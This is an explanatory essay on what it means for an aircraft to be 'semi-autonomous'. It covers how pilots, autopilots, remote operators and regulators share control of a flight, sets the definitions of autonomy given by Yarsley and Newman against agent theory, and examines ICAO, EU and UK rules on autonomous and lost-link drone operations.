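# Can an aircraft be "semi-autonomous"? Who or what is in charge when pilots and automation share control

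## What being in charge of an aircraft involves

People in aviation call an aircraft "semi-autonomous" if it does some of its tasks unaided, or if it acts alone while a person can step in. Some aviation writers reject the word as a contradiction in terms. Much of the disagreement is about who or what is in charge when people and machines fly an aircraft together. Even an ordinary airline flight raises this question.

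*Autopilot* (Hirschman, 2022), an article in a flight-training magazine, explains that an airliner's crew often switches on the autopilot shortly after take-off and switches it off on final approach, the last straight stretch before the runway. In between, possibly for many hours, machinery moves the controls, yet anyone on board would say that the captain is in charge. These facts don't conflict, because "in charge" covers at least five things: moving the controls, choosing what to do next, having the last word, supervising, and answering for the outcome. In a small aeroplane with one pilot and no autopilot, the same person does all five, so there is little reason to distinguish them. In an airliner, they are routinely divided among the crew and the automation.

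### Five parts of being in charge

Moving the controls is the most visible part of being in charge of an aircraft. On a gusty approach, a pilot pushes and pulls the control wheel to move the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. During cruise, the autopilot makes the same kind of movement.

Deciding what to do next is separate from handling the controls. If a line of thunderstorms lies across the route, the captain can decide to go around it to the north or south, or to turn back, without touching the controls. Air traffic controllers on the ground make some of these decisions too, because they give each flight its clearances. ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), the standards that the United Nations' civil aviation agency sets for its member states, defines a clearance as an authorization to proceed under conditions that a control unit specifies.

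Final authority is the power to settle a disagreement. If the first officer wants to continue an approach and the captain wants to break it off, the captain decides. A captain may go for weeks without having to use this authority.

Supervising means watching while able and willing to intervene. A captain who follows a first officer's landing with hands close to the controls is supervising, while a passenger who watches it through the window is only observing. An ICAO rule on simulated instrument flight, in which a pilot practises flying by the instruments alone, illustrates the difference. The aircraft must have fully functioning dual controls, and a qualified safety pilot must sit at one set of them. If the safety pilot cannot see well enough ahead and to each side, a "competent observer" must sit where he or she can see what the safety pilot cannot. The observer's job is to report what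 is there to the safety pilot, who can take over the aircraft.

Being in charge also means answering for the outcome. If someone in the cockpit enters a route incorrectly and the autopilot follows it accurately into prohibited airspace, the authorities will ask the captain to explain, even if the captain wasn't touching the controls.

### What an autopilot decides, and what fly-by-wire changes

Lawrence Sperry invented the first autopilot in 1912. Hirschman compares the original idea, which was to spare the pilot from holding a heading and an altitude for hours, to cruise control in a car. The principle is still simple. The pilot sets a target, say 35,000 feet, and the autopilot compares it with the altitude measured by sensors. If the aircraft is low, the autopilot raises the nose a little, then eases off as the gap closes. According to *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from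 the US Federal Aviation Administration, the type in most small aircraft controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the bank of the wings). It can hold a heading and an altitude, or the pilot can couple it to the navigation system to follow a programmed course or even an approach path towards the runway. Airliners add an autothrottle, which does a similar job for engine power.

An autopilot determines when and how far to move the control surfaces to reach a target, but not whether the target is sensible, where the flight should go, or whether a storm ahead justifies a detour. Pilots choose whether to switch it on, and the FAA tells trainees that they must learn both when to use it and when not to.

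An autopilot will steer steadily towards whatever target it is given, even a wrong one. In one sample of reports, pilots had failed to notice 44% of the errors in entering data or using the system, according to a 2015 industry document cited in the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), advisory guidance for airlines. The FAA uses the term "unintended autoflight state" for any situation in which the automation is guiding the aircraft contrary to what the pilots want, which can happen even when nothing has failed. In one of its examples, a pilot changes the route in the flight management system, the computer that holds the flight plan, and expects a level right turn at constant speed. Instead, the aircraft begins to roll left, the power starts to increase and the nose starts to rise. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and the autothrottle and flies back to the intended path by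 hand.

Another of the FAA's examples is less clear-cut. An aircraft on approach is sinking slightly below its path and losing speed when a warning sounds for wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The flight guidance system switches by itself to commands for escaping the wind shear, and the pilot decides not to interfere. The automation has made a small part of the decision about what to do next. The pilot also chose to leave the automation alone, but that is a less substantial choice than picking the manoeuvre.

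Fly-by-wire is separate from the autopilot, though people often confuse the two. In older aircraft, cables and rods connect the pilot's controls to the surfaces on the wings and tail. According to the FAA's handbook for pilots, fly-by-wire replaces that physical connection with an electrical interface. The pilot moves the stick or wheel, sensors turn the movement into a signal, a computer processes it, and an actuator moves the surface. This happens while the pilot is flying by hand with the autopilot off.

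In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the computer between the pilot and the control surfaces does not have to pass on exactly what the pilot asked for. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) gives the example of preventing a stall, in which the wing loses lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle. Engineers can let the pilot pull the wheel back freely and still use software to limit how far the elevator comes up. Flight-control software that keeps the aircraft within set limits is called envelope protection. Moving the controls therefore has two layers, with the pilot moving the wheel and the computer calculating how far the surface moves.

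### The pilot in command

Aviation law assigns some of these five things to one named person, the pilot in command. ICAO defines this person as the pilot designated by the operator (an airline, for instance), or by the owner in general aviation, as "in command and charged with the safe conduct of a flight". Brazil's civil aviation agency prints this definition in its glossary entry, ANAC's *pilot-in-command*, alongside a second ICAO wording, which describes the pilot responsible for the operation and safety of the aircraft during flight time. Neither definition requires the pilot to be handling the controls.

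Under ICAO's rules, a pilot can be in charge of an aircraft without handling the controls. The pilot in command is responsible for operating the aircraft in accordance with the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", and may depart from those rules only where safety makes it absolutely necessary. A separate clause gives the same person "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft" while in command. The rules therefore assign responsibility and final authority to the same person, even when someone or something else is moving the controls.

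The pilot in command remains responsible even when a machine works out the manoeuvre. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, which picks up signals from other aircraft and, when one comes too close, advises the pilot to climb or descend. ICAO describes the system's function as giving advice, and says the pilot in command remains responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres that follow that advice.

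### How two pilots already divide the job

Pilots shared the work of flying before computers were involved. An airliner has a captain, who is normally the pilot in command, and a first officer, who is second in command. At any moment, one of them is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. Either can take either role, regardless of rank, and they commonly swap between flights.

The FAA defines the two pilots' jobs. The pilot flying manages the aircraft's path and energy (its combination of speed, height and thrust) and avoids any task that would distract from this. The pilot monitoring tracks the aircraft's state and instructions from air traffic control, and takes on other tasks, such as talking to the company. Both pilots watch the path and must be able to fly the aircraft by hand. To exchange roles, one pilot assigns the job aloud and the other accepts it aloud, with a short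 briefing on what the aircraft is doing.

When the first officer is the pilot flying, he or she moves the controls and makes most of the small choices, such as when to slow down. The captain supervises, has the final say and is accountable for the flight. If the first officer switches on the autopilot, only one of the five things, moving the controls, has clearly passed to the automation. The first officer still chooses the targets and now also has to supervise the autopilot.

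The FAA goes further and holds that the pilot flying is "always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off", because it defines controlling the flightpath as adjusting it with any suitable combination of manual and autoflight inputs. On that definition, an autopilot is a tool that somebody uses to control an aircraft, and it could not be in control itself however much of the work it did. This is a sensible way to train pilots to stay attentive, but it is a regulator's choice about how to use a word, and it leaves open how much of the decision-making a machine might do.

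When the captain is the pilot flying, the first officer monitors and does not have final authority. But the FAA wants the pilot monitoring to intervene in stages if the path goes wrong: first to point out the deviation, then to suggest a remedy, then, if necessary, to take the controls. On a normal approach, the exchange may end with the monitoring pilot calling "One dot high", meaning one mark above the proper descent path on the instrument, and the other pilot correcting it. If the pilot flying fails to respond to two challenges in a row, the monitoring pilot announces "I have control, going around" and climbs away from the runway. A first officer who does this to a captain becomes the pilot flying but does not thereby become the pilot in command. The procedure depends on the first officer being able to intervene without having final authority.

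Being in charge of an aircraft also involves supervising its automation. In the Federal Register (1999), the FAA wrote that it expected crews to notice when an autopilot was not doing its job safely and to correct the problem in time. It quoted certification guidelines under which at least one pilot should monitor the autopilot's performance at all times. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016) that airline pilots had gone from flying manually to spending most of their time monitoring flight deck systems.

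### When nobody is on board

An "unmanned" aircraft has no pilot on board, but people elsewhere can still be in charge of it. ICAO defines a remotely piloted aircraft as an unmanned aircraft that someone pilots from a remote pilot station. A data link, called the command and control link, connects the station to the aircraft. The remote pilot has duties essential to the operation and handles the flight controls "as appropriate", which leaves room for an autopilot on board. All five parts of being in charge can stay with people, just as they can in an airliner. An aircraft flies itself, in the ordinary sense, when its own systems also choose what to do next without waiting for anyone's command.

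The two cases overlap when the data link fails, a situation called lost link. The remote pilot can no longer move the controls or change the plan, and the aircraft follows whatever instructions its software contains for that situation. ICAO requires operators to describe their procedures for link failure when they apply for permission to fly a remotely piloted aircraft over another country. People have therefore chosen before take-off what the aircraft will do, and nobody can change it until the link returns.

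The unmanned free balloon is an odder case, because it has no engine or pilot and goes where the wind carries it. ICAO still requires a heavy one to carry at least two independent devices for ending the flight of its payload, and requires the operator to trigger the termination devices if a malfunction makes further flight hazardous. Of the five parts of being in charge, the operator clearly has supervision and the last word, even though there is hardly any moving of the controls.

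The words people choose for these arrangements have practical effects. A crew that thinks of the autopilot as the one flying may feel less need to watch it. A supervisor needs working controls and permission to use them, whereas an observer needs neither. When a flight goes wrong, blame tends to fall on whoever was supposed to be in charge. For similar reasons, the FAA warns airlines against writing policies that deal only with the use of automation. In its view, such policies can shift responsibility for the aircraft's path onto the automated system, when it should stay with the pilots throughout.

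## The argument that "semi-autonomous" is a contradiction

Some engineers routinely use the disputed term "semi-autonomous". The Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI, 2021), a British research body, considered what the cockpit of a self-flying aircraft should contain. It reasoned that the aircraft might not need a cockpit if no human will ever have to intervene. But if a trained member of the cabin crew must be able to take control in an emergency, the aircraft needs controls and displays that allow a quick change from "fully autonomous to semi-autonomous flight".

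Two aviation writers, Thomas Yarsley and Daniel Newman, argue that nothing can be partly autonomous. Yarsley objects to the term "semi-autonomous", and Newman objects to two related terms, "supervised autonomy" and "levels of autonomy". Neither numbers his premises, but the reasoning is easy to break into steps. They disagree about which aircraft are autonomous, more than their shared conclusion suggests.

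### Yarsley: nobody can take over

Yarsley, a pilot who also trains pilots, wrote his article for Air Facts Journal some time after the January 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant, which he lists among his reasons for taking pilots out of aircraft. He calls "semi-autonomous" one of his favourite oxymorons. In its most basic sense, he writes, "autonomous" means "in charge". An autonomous aircraft still has to obey the rules, so it must keep out of restricted airspace like anyone else. Within the rules it has full authority, and no outsider can usurp that authority at any time. In steps:

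1. An aircraft is autonomous only if its own control system is in charge of it.
2. A control system is in charge only if it has full authority to operate within the rules, which nobody outside the system can take away at any time.
3. Anyone with a takeover button, a set of flight controls or a remote-control link can take that authority away.
4. An aircraft with any of these is therefore not autonomous, and the word "semi-autonomous" credits it with a share of something it doesn't have at all.

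Yarsley concludes that a truly autonomous aircraft has no cockpit, no levers, no pilots on board or elsewhere, and no "I've got it" button.

Yarsley also requires an autonomous system to make decisions. He describes a flight as a continuous series of choices between keeping to the plan and changing it, which someone or something has to make as they arise. If a thunderstorm appears directly ahead, an autopilot that is holding a heading will keep holding it until the pilot sets another. Yarsley's autonomous control system would compare its available resources, such as spare fuel or the ability to climb, with the obstacle and fly around the storm, putting safety ahead of reaching the destination. Autopilots follow their pilots' instructions, and Yarsley considers obeying and deciding to be mutually exclusive.

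Yarsley's definition is so demanding that it excludes the aircraft pictured in his own article about autonomous aircraft, the NASA Global Hawk. A reader pointed out in a comment beneath the article that this large unmanned research aircraft always has a pilot at a ground station who can alter its programmed path.

### Newman: nobody is supervising

Daniel Newman (2020), in *Coming to Terms*, an article for the vertical-flight magazine *Vertiflite*, objects to published scales that rank systems by "level of autonomy". He would rather people spoke of levels of automation, with autonomy as the highest. An "eminent colleague" of his coined the phrase "supervised autonomy" to calm nervous stakeholders during development, and Newman grants that it can be useful. He still thinks it is an oxymoron, for these reasons:

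1. A person or system performs a task autonomously if nobody is supervising, and not otherwise.
2. To supervise is to watch while able and willing to intervene.
3. At any given moment, either somebody is supervising the task or nobody is.
4. At any given moment, then, the task is autonomous or it isn't, and "supervised autonomy" describes a task that somebody both is and is not supervising.

On this account, autonomy depends on how a machine is used. Newman writes that the developer creates automation, while the user grants autonomy by trusting the system enough to stop overseeing it and by accepting liability for what it does. A drone could therefore stop being autonomous when a more cautious operator takes over.

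Newman also argues that a machine's sophistication has no bearing on whether it is autonomous, so even a modern lift can be. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), which covers self-driving cars among other machines, instead ties a system's autonomy to the range of goals it can pursue, so a car with simple lane-keeping has only a little. Newman rejects any test of this kind because someone would have to decide how complicated a task must be to count, and he thinks the answer would be arbitrary.

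Newman distinguishes supervision from mere observation and judges the different combinations of watching and being able to act. The table compares his verdicts with those that follow from Yarsley's definition.

| Is a person watching? | Can that person act? | Newman | Yarsley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, and would | Not autonomous (supervision) | Not autonomous |
| Yes | Yes, but would not | Autonomous, by implication | Not autonomous |
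| Yes | No | Autonomous (observation) | Autonomous, if the system makes the decisions |
| No | Yes | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
| No | No | Autonomous | Autonomous, if the system makes the decisions |

Newman uses a machine on Mars as his example of watching without being able to act. Signals take so long to reach it that nobody on Earth can steer it from moment to moment, so its operators have to let it work autonomously. Newman doesn't discuss a watcher who could act but never would. His wording implies that this watcher isn't supervising, because he makes willingness to intervene part of supervision.

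### Where the two definitions part

If the operator of a delivery drone with a working stop button goes to lunch, Newman would say the drone is flying autonomously because nobody is watching it. Yarsley would disagree, because the operator could come back and press the button. Once the operator is watching again, Newman would no longer call the drone autonomous, although the drone itself has not changed. Yarsley would call it autonomous only if the button were removed.

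Yarsley and Newman would disagree in the same way about ATI's aircraft, which has an emergency cockpit. Yarsley would say it was never autonomous, and Newman that it was autonomous as long as the cabin crew member was busy with the passengers.

The two tests give the reverse results for a very simple machine, a rubber-powered model aeroplane. It is autonomous by Newman's test because nobody can control it once it is launched, but it fails Yarsley's because it has no plan to make decisions about.

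Yarsley and Newman also give engineers different advice. Yarsley insists that designers have to build autonomy in from the start and cannot add it later. That is a claim about engineering, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "in charge". A company could fit decision-making software to an existing aircraft and then remove the cockpit, and the result would satisfy his definition, even if this were a poor way to build an aircraft. Newman expects something like this to happen. He describes starting with a difficult crewed mission, automating more and more of the work, and then leaving each task to the machine once people trust it to do that task.

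Newman describes autonomy both as the absence of supervision and as something that a user grants out of trust, and these usually go together but not always. If a pilot dozes off with the autopilot on, the autopilot is autonomous in the first sense, because no one is watching it, but not in the second, because the pilot has granted it nothing. The Mars case raises a milder version of the difficulty, since the operators never had the option of supervising. Newman could reply that they consented when they launched the machine, knowing how far away it would be. That seems fair, but the designers who left out the means of control had already settled part of the matter, and the user could only choose whether to launch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which is about software, goes further and treats autonomy entirely as a design decision, measured by how far developers meant the system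 to run without its user's involvement.

The strict sense of "autonomy" therefore has two versions, nobody able to intervene (Yarsley) and nobody supervising (Newman).

### Trying the definitions on human pilots

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusions has to reject the definitions. Yarsley and Newman both claim to explain what "autonomous" already means, rather than give it a new meaning (Newman quotes a dictionary, which has "self-governing"). An explanation like that can go wrong by giving strange answers in familiar cases. Human pilots are a fair test because Newman states that his definition covers people as well as systems, and Yarsley introduces his control system as something that makes the decisions pilots make.

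#### The captain

Under the FAA's procedure, if a captain flying an approach stops responding to challenges, the first officer takes over. Somebody else can therefore interrupt her whenever she is flying. If autonomy requires authority that nobody else can take away, no captain in a two-pilot crew appears to have it. Yet Yarsley says that "autonomous" means "in charge", and if anybody on an airliner is in charge, it is the captain.

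Yarsley could correctly answer that the first officer has taken the controls but not command, since the captain remains pilot in command throughout. But if a captain can lose the controls for a minute and still be in charge, perhaps an automated aircraft can too, in which case the "I've got it" button doesn't rule out autonomy.

A better reply relies on Yarsley's word "external". The first officer is part of the crew, the crew as a whole runs the flight, and nobody on the ground can reach the controls. This explains why a captain with a colleague seems to be in charge in a way that an autopilot with a pilot does not. But it is hard to say where the boundary should go. A pilot in a highly automated aircraft is just as much on board as the first officer was. If the boundary goes around the whole aircraft, pilot included, every ordinary airliner is autonomous and the word is useless. Yarsley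 needs to draw it around the machinery alone, so that the pilot counts as an outsider. He is entitled to do that, because he wants to know whether the machinery is in charge. But he is then judging the captain as a member of a team and the machine by itself, and on those terms a machine will always look less autonomous than a person.

Whether a machine counts as autonomous also depends on which powers outsiders have over it, since someone may be able to stop a machine without having any say in what it should do. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper on AI assistants, distinguishes a mandate from ownership. A mandate is an authorization to act on someone's behalf, which that person can revoke. An owner keeps the system running and can shut it down. For Ferreira, a system is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, though it should still have an owner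 who can effectively shut it down. On this view, a machine with a stop button can be autonomous, but not if a customer can withdraw the job. Most imaginable air taxis would therefore not be autonomous, whether or not they had a cockpit.

Under Newman's definition, the captain isn't autonomous either, because her first officer is watching her and is able and willing to intervene. Newman can accept this more easily than Yarsley can, since he never equated autonomy with being in charge. Oddly, though, the definition implies that when two pilots monitor each other properly, neither is autonomous, and each would become so if the other stopped paying attention. Newman also allows the supervisor to be another machine, so the software in an aircraft with envelope protection might count as a solo pilot's supervisor.

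#### The student pilot

Both writers would say that a student pilot flying a light aircraft isn't autonomous while an instructor sits alongside with a second set of controls. The strict answer sounds right here, and most people would say that the student flies independently only once the instructor gets out. Newman compares supervised operation to riding with training wheels.

What happens next is less tidy. Suppose that the instructor stands beside the runway with a radio during that first solo. She can watch, and she can tell the student to go around, but she can't move the controls. Her ability to intervene is real and much weaker than it was. Newman needs a yes or a no at this point. He could say that she is supervising the decision to land, where a word on the radio may be enough, and only observing the handling of the aircraft, where it isn't. That is a good answer, and it preserves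 the binary by dividing one task into two. (He himself writes at one point of the "level of supervision", which suggests that supervision, at least, comes in amounts.)

The other difficulty is that neither strict definition distinguishes a student who needs rescuing on every landing from one who has flown for ten hours without the instructor touching anything. Both have an instructor alongside, and neither is autonomous by either definition. Calling both students non-autonomous leaves out the difference an instructor most wants to know about.

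Newman has a reply, which is that the students differ in capability, and he agrees that a system can be extraordinarily capable while someone is still overseeing it. On his usage, the second student is ready for autonomy but hasn't been given it yet. Flying schools work in much this way, because a student may be good enough to fly solo some time before anyone allows it. The reply shows that a strict speaker can describe everything a loose speaker can, if he has other words for it, but not that the loose speaker is contradicting himself.

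#### Willingness to intervene

In Newman's definition, a supervisor has to be willing to act as well as able. Two remote operators might each watch a drone fly perfectly, when only one of them would have stepped in if something had gone wrong. Recordings of the two flights would not show any difference in supervision, but the drone whose operator would not have stepped in was flying autonomously, while the other was supervised.

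People can sometimes know whether a flight is autonomous before anything goes wrong. Willingness is a disposition that a person has now, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The operator's instructions and what she did the last time a drone strayed, for example, can be good evidence of her willingness. Even where the evidence is poor, there may still be a fact about whether she is willing. So the objection does not undermine Newman's logic.

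It does more damage to the definition's usefulness. An inspector can check before take-off whether an operator has a working control link, but can't check nearly as well how she would use it. That may be one attraction of UK law's definition, which, according to the Law Commission (2025), depends only on whether a remote pilot can intervene.

Willingness to intervene is also conditional. An operator may be ready to prevent a collision but willing to let the drone make a rough landing. Newman could divide the work again, into collision avoidance, which the operator supervises, and landing, which she doesn't. Whenever a case seems to fall in the middle, he can get a yes-or-no answer by dividing the tasks or the time more finely.

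### The same dispute about software agents

Computer scientists who study software agents, programs that pursue goals on somebody's behalf, have argued over the same point since the 1990s. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) divides things into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object has attributes and can take part in actions. An agent is an object with at least one goal, even if the goal is someone else's, so a cup becomes an agent when a person uses it to hold coffee. An autonomous agent also has at least one motivation, a desire or preference from which it generates its own goals. The paper's example is a factory robot that fits tyres to cars and, if its power runs low, can replace that goal with the goal of recharging.

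In the notation they use, an autonomous agent is an agent for which

motivations ≠ { }

An agent is autonomous in this sense if its set of motivations is not empty. A set is either empty or it isn't, so no agent can be half-autonomous. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, call this kind of autonomy absolute, "without dimension or measure of degree", though they admit in passing that they are ignoring the possibility of degrees in goal generation itself. They contrast it with a weaker view, common in practical work, that autonomy is independence from others and comes in degrees.

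This supports Yarsley and Newman on the question of degrees but counts against them on supervision. Luck and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent may decide to accept supervision because that serves its interests, as people do when they defer to an expert. The agent remains autonomous even when it depends on somebody else for a particular goal. So a person can hold that autonomy is all or nothing and still see no contradiction in "supervised autonomy". Newman's argument that the phrase is contradictory works only because he defines autonomy as the absence of supervision.

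The test of generating one's own goals gives an unclear result for Yarsley's aircraft. Its two built-in priorities, safety and then arrival, look rather like motivations, and it generates a goal from them when it detours around a storm. But its passengers choose the destination. One of Yarsley's readers similarly refused to call some Airbus test flights autonomous, partly because the airliner did not decide where or when to go. By that standard, an autonomous aircraft would have to choose its own destination, and few people would want to board it. Luck and colleagues raise a related worry that absolute autonomy could be very dangerous in tank or missile control, and they advise against being dogmatic about the word in practical situations.

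Cristiano Castelfranchi, who works on the theory of cooperation between agents, calls autonomy a relational concept in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995). In *Founding Autonomy* (2004), he and Rino Falcone say that an agent is autonomous from its environment or from other agents with respect to a resource it needs and a goal it is pursuing. Otherwise it depends on them. Sanchis, in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007), writes the relation between agents as a triplet, (X, Y, B), where X is autonomous from Y about B.

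Asking whether an aircraft is autonomous is therefore incomplete, like asking whether a town is to the north, unless we say from whom and at what task. A drone may be autonomous from its remote pilot in keeping level but depend on her to decide where to divert in bad weather. The answer can also change during a flight. *Test Agents* (2018), a paper on software testing that uses Castelfranchi's definition, notes that an agent may be able to do a task alone at one time but need help with it later because it has run short of some resource. A drone that loses its satellite navigation signal is in that position.

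Sanchis also separates two questions that Yarsley conflates. The first is whether autonomy is global, applying to the whole agent, or partial, applying to it in some respect. The second is whether autonomy is absolute or has levels. Yarsley treats autonomy as global and absolute, so an aircraft either has it or lacks it. Newman treats it as partial and absolute, so an aircraft is either autonomous or not at each task. Sanchis also favours partial, absolute autonomy, and he built a small program to illustrate it. The program travels around a network of computers and can choose and change how it moves, so he counts it as autonomous about movement. It cannot choose or change how it detects a leftover copy of itself or how it perceives the sites it visits, so he counts it as non-autonomous in those two respects.

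*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) describes two choices a person makes when handing over a task, which help to state more exactly what many people mean by "semi-autonomous". The first is how fully to specify the task. "Hold 35,000 feet" is closed delegation, because it leaves the machine almost nothing to work out. "Get this parcel to the hospital" is open delegation, because the machine has to find a plan and sometimes choose between alternatives, a freedom the paper calls discretion. The second choice is who will check that the work has been successful. The person can keep the check, give it to the machine or a third party, or do without one.

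How much discretion an operator gives a machine and how closely she supervises it are independent choices. Yarsley assumes that no one can intervene once a machine makes its own decisions, but an operator can give a drone an open task and still monitor its progress, ready to stop it. The drone isn't autonomous in either strict sense. It isn't merely following instructions either, because she hasn't told it which way to go. It therefore fits neither side of Yarsley's contrast between autopilots that obey and systems that decide.

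### One decision and a whole flight

The idea that being in charge can't be shared is partly right. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet above the runway, the automation is set to land and the pilot wants to go around. The aircraft will either land or climb away. If the pilot's override works, she controls that decision at that moment, and if the automation can block it, the automation does. When two parties are both moving a control surface, its angle can be an average of their inputs, but a question with only two answers can't be settled by averaging.

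But a flight involves many such questions. Yarsley himself describes flying as a continuous string of decisions, and that description doesn't require the same party to settle all of them. His definition does, because the words "at any time" mean that an autonomous system must have the last word on every decision at every moment. An aircraft that fails this test may still have the last word on some decisions. Yarsley can consistently refuse to call any such aircraft autonomous, but the aircraft he excludes differ from one another, and "semi-autonomous" is one attempt, if a vague one, to name the range between all and none.

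Newman comes close to conceding this. He considers a drone whose operator trusts it to take off, navigate and land in good conditions but supervises it during anything harder. Others have called this "partial autonomy", but Newman replies that no single task is partially autonomous and that the mission is a mix of supervised and unsupervised tasks. Someone who calls the drone semi-autonomous because it does some of its tasks unaided can agree with all of this. The other common use of the term is for an aircraft that does everything alone while a person watches and can step in. That use contradicts Newman's definition because each task has a supervisor.

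Even that contradiction depends on the length of time the speaker has in mind. Newman hopes that one operator will eventually be responsible for many drones. Suppose an operator has ten and looks at each for six seconds in every minute, ready to intervene if she sees something wrong. Judged moment by moment, each drone is supervised for those six seconds and autonomous for the other 54. Over an hour's flight, it goes back and forth between the two sixty times and is autonomous for nine-tenths of the time.

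## How civil and military rules define an autonomous aircraft

How regulators define an autonomous aircraft determines which aircraft a rule covers, but they have not agreed on a definition. ICAO wrote something close to Yarsley's either/or view into its guidance years before he argued for it. The US Department of Defense, however, officially defines "semi-autonomous" and also recognises supervised autonomy, which Newman considers a contradiction.

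### ICAO's two definitions

In Circular 328, its 2011 guidance on unmanned aircraft, ICAO defined an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". The glossary entry *autonomous aircraft*, from Brazil's ANAC, reprints the definition along with a passage from ICAO on which aircraft it left out. ICAO considered the remote pilot essential to safe and predictable flight among other traffic, so it excluded fully autonomous operations, unmanned free balloons and any other aircraft that nobody can manage in real time.

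This definition allows no degrees of autonomy, since an aircraft either lets a pilot intervene or doesn't. A single button on the ground that orders the aircraft to land would presumably disqualify it. But ICAO left out Yarsley's other requirement, that an autonomous system has to make decisions, so the rubber-powered model aeroplane that fails Yarsley's test meets ICAO's definition.

ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (2015) gives the same definition and also defines an autonomous operation as one that a remotely piloted aircraft carries out "without pilot intervention" in managing the flight. Both terms carry an asterisk, which means they have no official status within ICAO.

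The first definition depends on whether an aircraft allows a pilot to intervene, and the second on whether a pilot does intervene during a flight. Suppose a remote pilot watches a survey drone for an hour over a working link and never needs to touch the controls. The drone isn't an autonomous aircraft, because she could have intervened at any time, but under a literal reading of the second definition the hour was an autonomous operation. ICAO probably didn't mean to include such a flight, and one could argue that watching the drone was part of managing it. The wording doesn't settle the matter, because the manual's glossary doesn't define "management of the flight".

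ICAO now has a list of frequently used drone terms on its website, with no entry for "autonomous". It describes unmanned aircraft as either "remotely and fully controlled from another place" or pre-programmed to fly without intervention. Many working drones fall between these two, flying a programmed route while a pilot watches and occasionally changes it.

### When the link fails

The two ICAO definitions cause the most trouble when a drone loses its data link. Take a camera drone that is inspecting a power line:

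1. Before take-off, the remote pilot loads a route and a set of instructions for a lost link. The drone is to climb to 100 metres, fly back along a set corridor and land where it started.
2. For 20 minutes the drone follows the route. The pilot watches and can change the route whenever she likes.
3. The link fails. The drone's software waits a few seconds in case the link comes back, then starts on the lost-link instructions.
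4. The drone flies home and lands, with the pilot unable to do anything about it.

From step 3 onwards the drone is operating without pilot intervention, so under ICAO's second definition the flight has become an autonomous operation, even though nobody has altered the software. If the link returns halfway home and the pilot takes over, the operation is no longer autonomous. The first definition gives no clear answer, because the designers built the drone to allow intervention but the pilot can't intervene while the link is down.

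In *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for the June 2017 Montréal meeting of ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft, Shively (2017) pointed out that the 2015 manual excluded autonomous aircraft and their operations from its scope. Lost-link flights, in which nobody can command the aircraft, counted as autonomous under the manual's wording, so the panel had inadvertently excluded them from its remit. The manual nevertheless discusses them in six of its chapters.

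Regulation 2019/947, the EU's rules for operating drones, defines an autonomous operation as one in which an unmanned aircraft operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene" (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025). The EU took the word "operation" from ICAO's second definition and the test of possible intervention from its first. This fixes one of the two problems, because an uneventful hour that a pilot supervises no longer counts as autonomous, since the pilot could have intervened. Read literally, though, the definition still covers the camera drone's flight home.

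The UK has the same definition, but its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) makes an exception for pre-programmed emergency procedures. Under the CAA's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, a drone that follows such a procedure, such as returning home after losing its link, is not conducting an autonomous operation. That is a sensible result for the camera drone. It is less clear whether the exception covers a drone that loses its link, searches the ground with its camera and picks a field to land in, because a person programmed the search but did not choose the field.

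The CAA also warns against confusing autonomous operations with automatic ones, in which a drone follows pre-programmed instructions while the remote pilot can still intervene. Neither term covers a drone that works out its own route while a pilot watches and can step in. Its operation isn't autonomous, because the pilot can intervene, or automatic, because nobody programmed the route. People who call a drone "semi-autonomous" often mean something like this, so the word fills a gap in the official vocabulary.

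### Shively's answer: look at the software

Jay Shively presented the 2017 paper for the panel's working group on human factors. He wanted to bring lost-link flights back within the panel's scope, so he defined autonomy partly by the kind of software in use. He also objected to calling a whole aircraft automated or autonomous, and classified individual systems on board instead. A drone may navigate by itself while a person handles its communications. It may also fly itself in the cruise but need a person for take-off and landing.

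Shively's main distinction is between deterministic and nondeterministic systems. A deterministic system follows pre-set rules and always gives the same output for the same inputs, so its designer can predict what it will do. A nondeterministic system can't be reliably predicted from its inputs and may respond differently to the same ones over time. Shively mentions artificial intelligence and machine learning as possible examples. Combining this distinction with the pilot's ability to intervene gives six cases.

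| Software | Pilot can intervene | Pilot cannot, because the link is lost | Pilot cannot, because of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 1. Automation | 2. Automation | 3. Automation |
| Unpredictable | 4. Human/autonomy teaming | 5. Autonomy | 6. Autonomy |

For case 3, Shively suggests a system that meters fuel to the engine, which a pilot doesn't need to adjust directly. He doesn't expect designers to prevent pilots from controlling anything as complex as navigation. His example of case 4 is a system that analyses information and offers the pilot options. He calls cases 5 and 6 hypothetical, and in 2017 he did not expect any part of a remotely piloted aircraft in civil airspace to count as autonomous in the short term.

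The table works well for the camera drone. When the link fails, the drone's navigation system moves from case 1 to case 2. Both cases are automation, so the software, which hasn't changed, keeps the same name.

But the difficulty returns in the bottom row. Suppose a drone plans its route with learning software that is unpredictable in Shively's sense. While the link works, the drone is in case 4. When the link fails, it moves to case 5 and becomes autonomous, again without any change to its software. Shively could reply that losing contact with an unpredictable machine is more serious than losing contact with a predictable one, and that the label should reflect this. That is a good reason for regulators to treat the two kinds of drone differently, but he has still solved the lost-link problem only for predictable drones.

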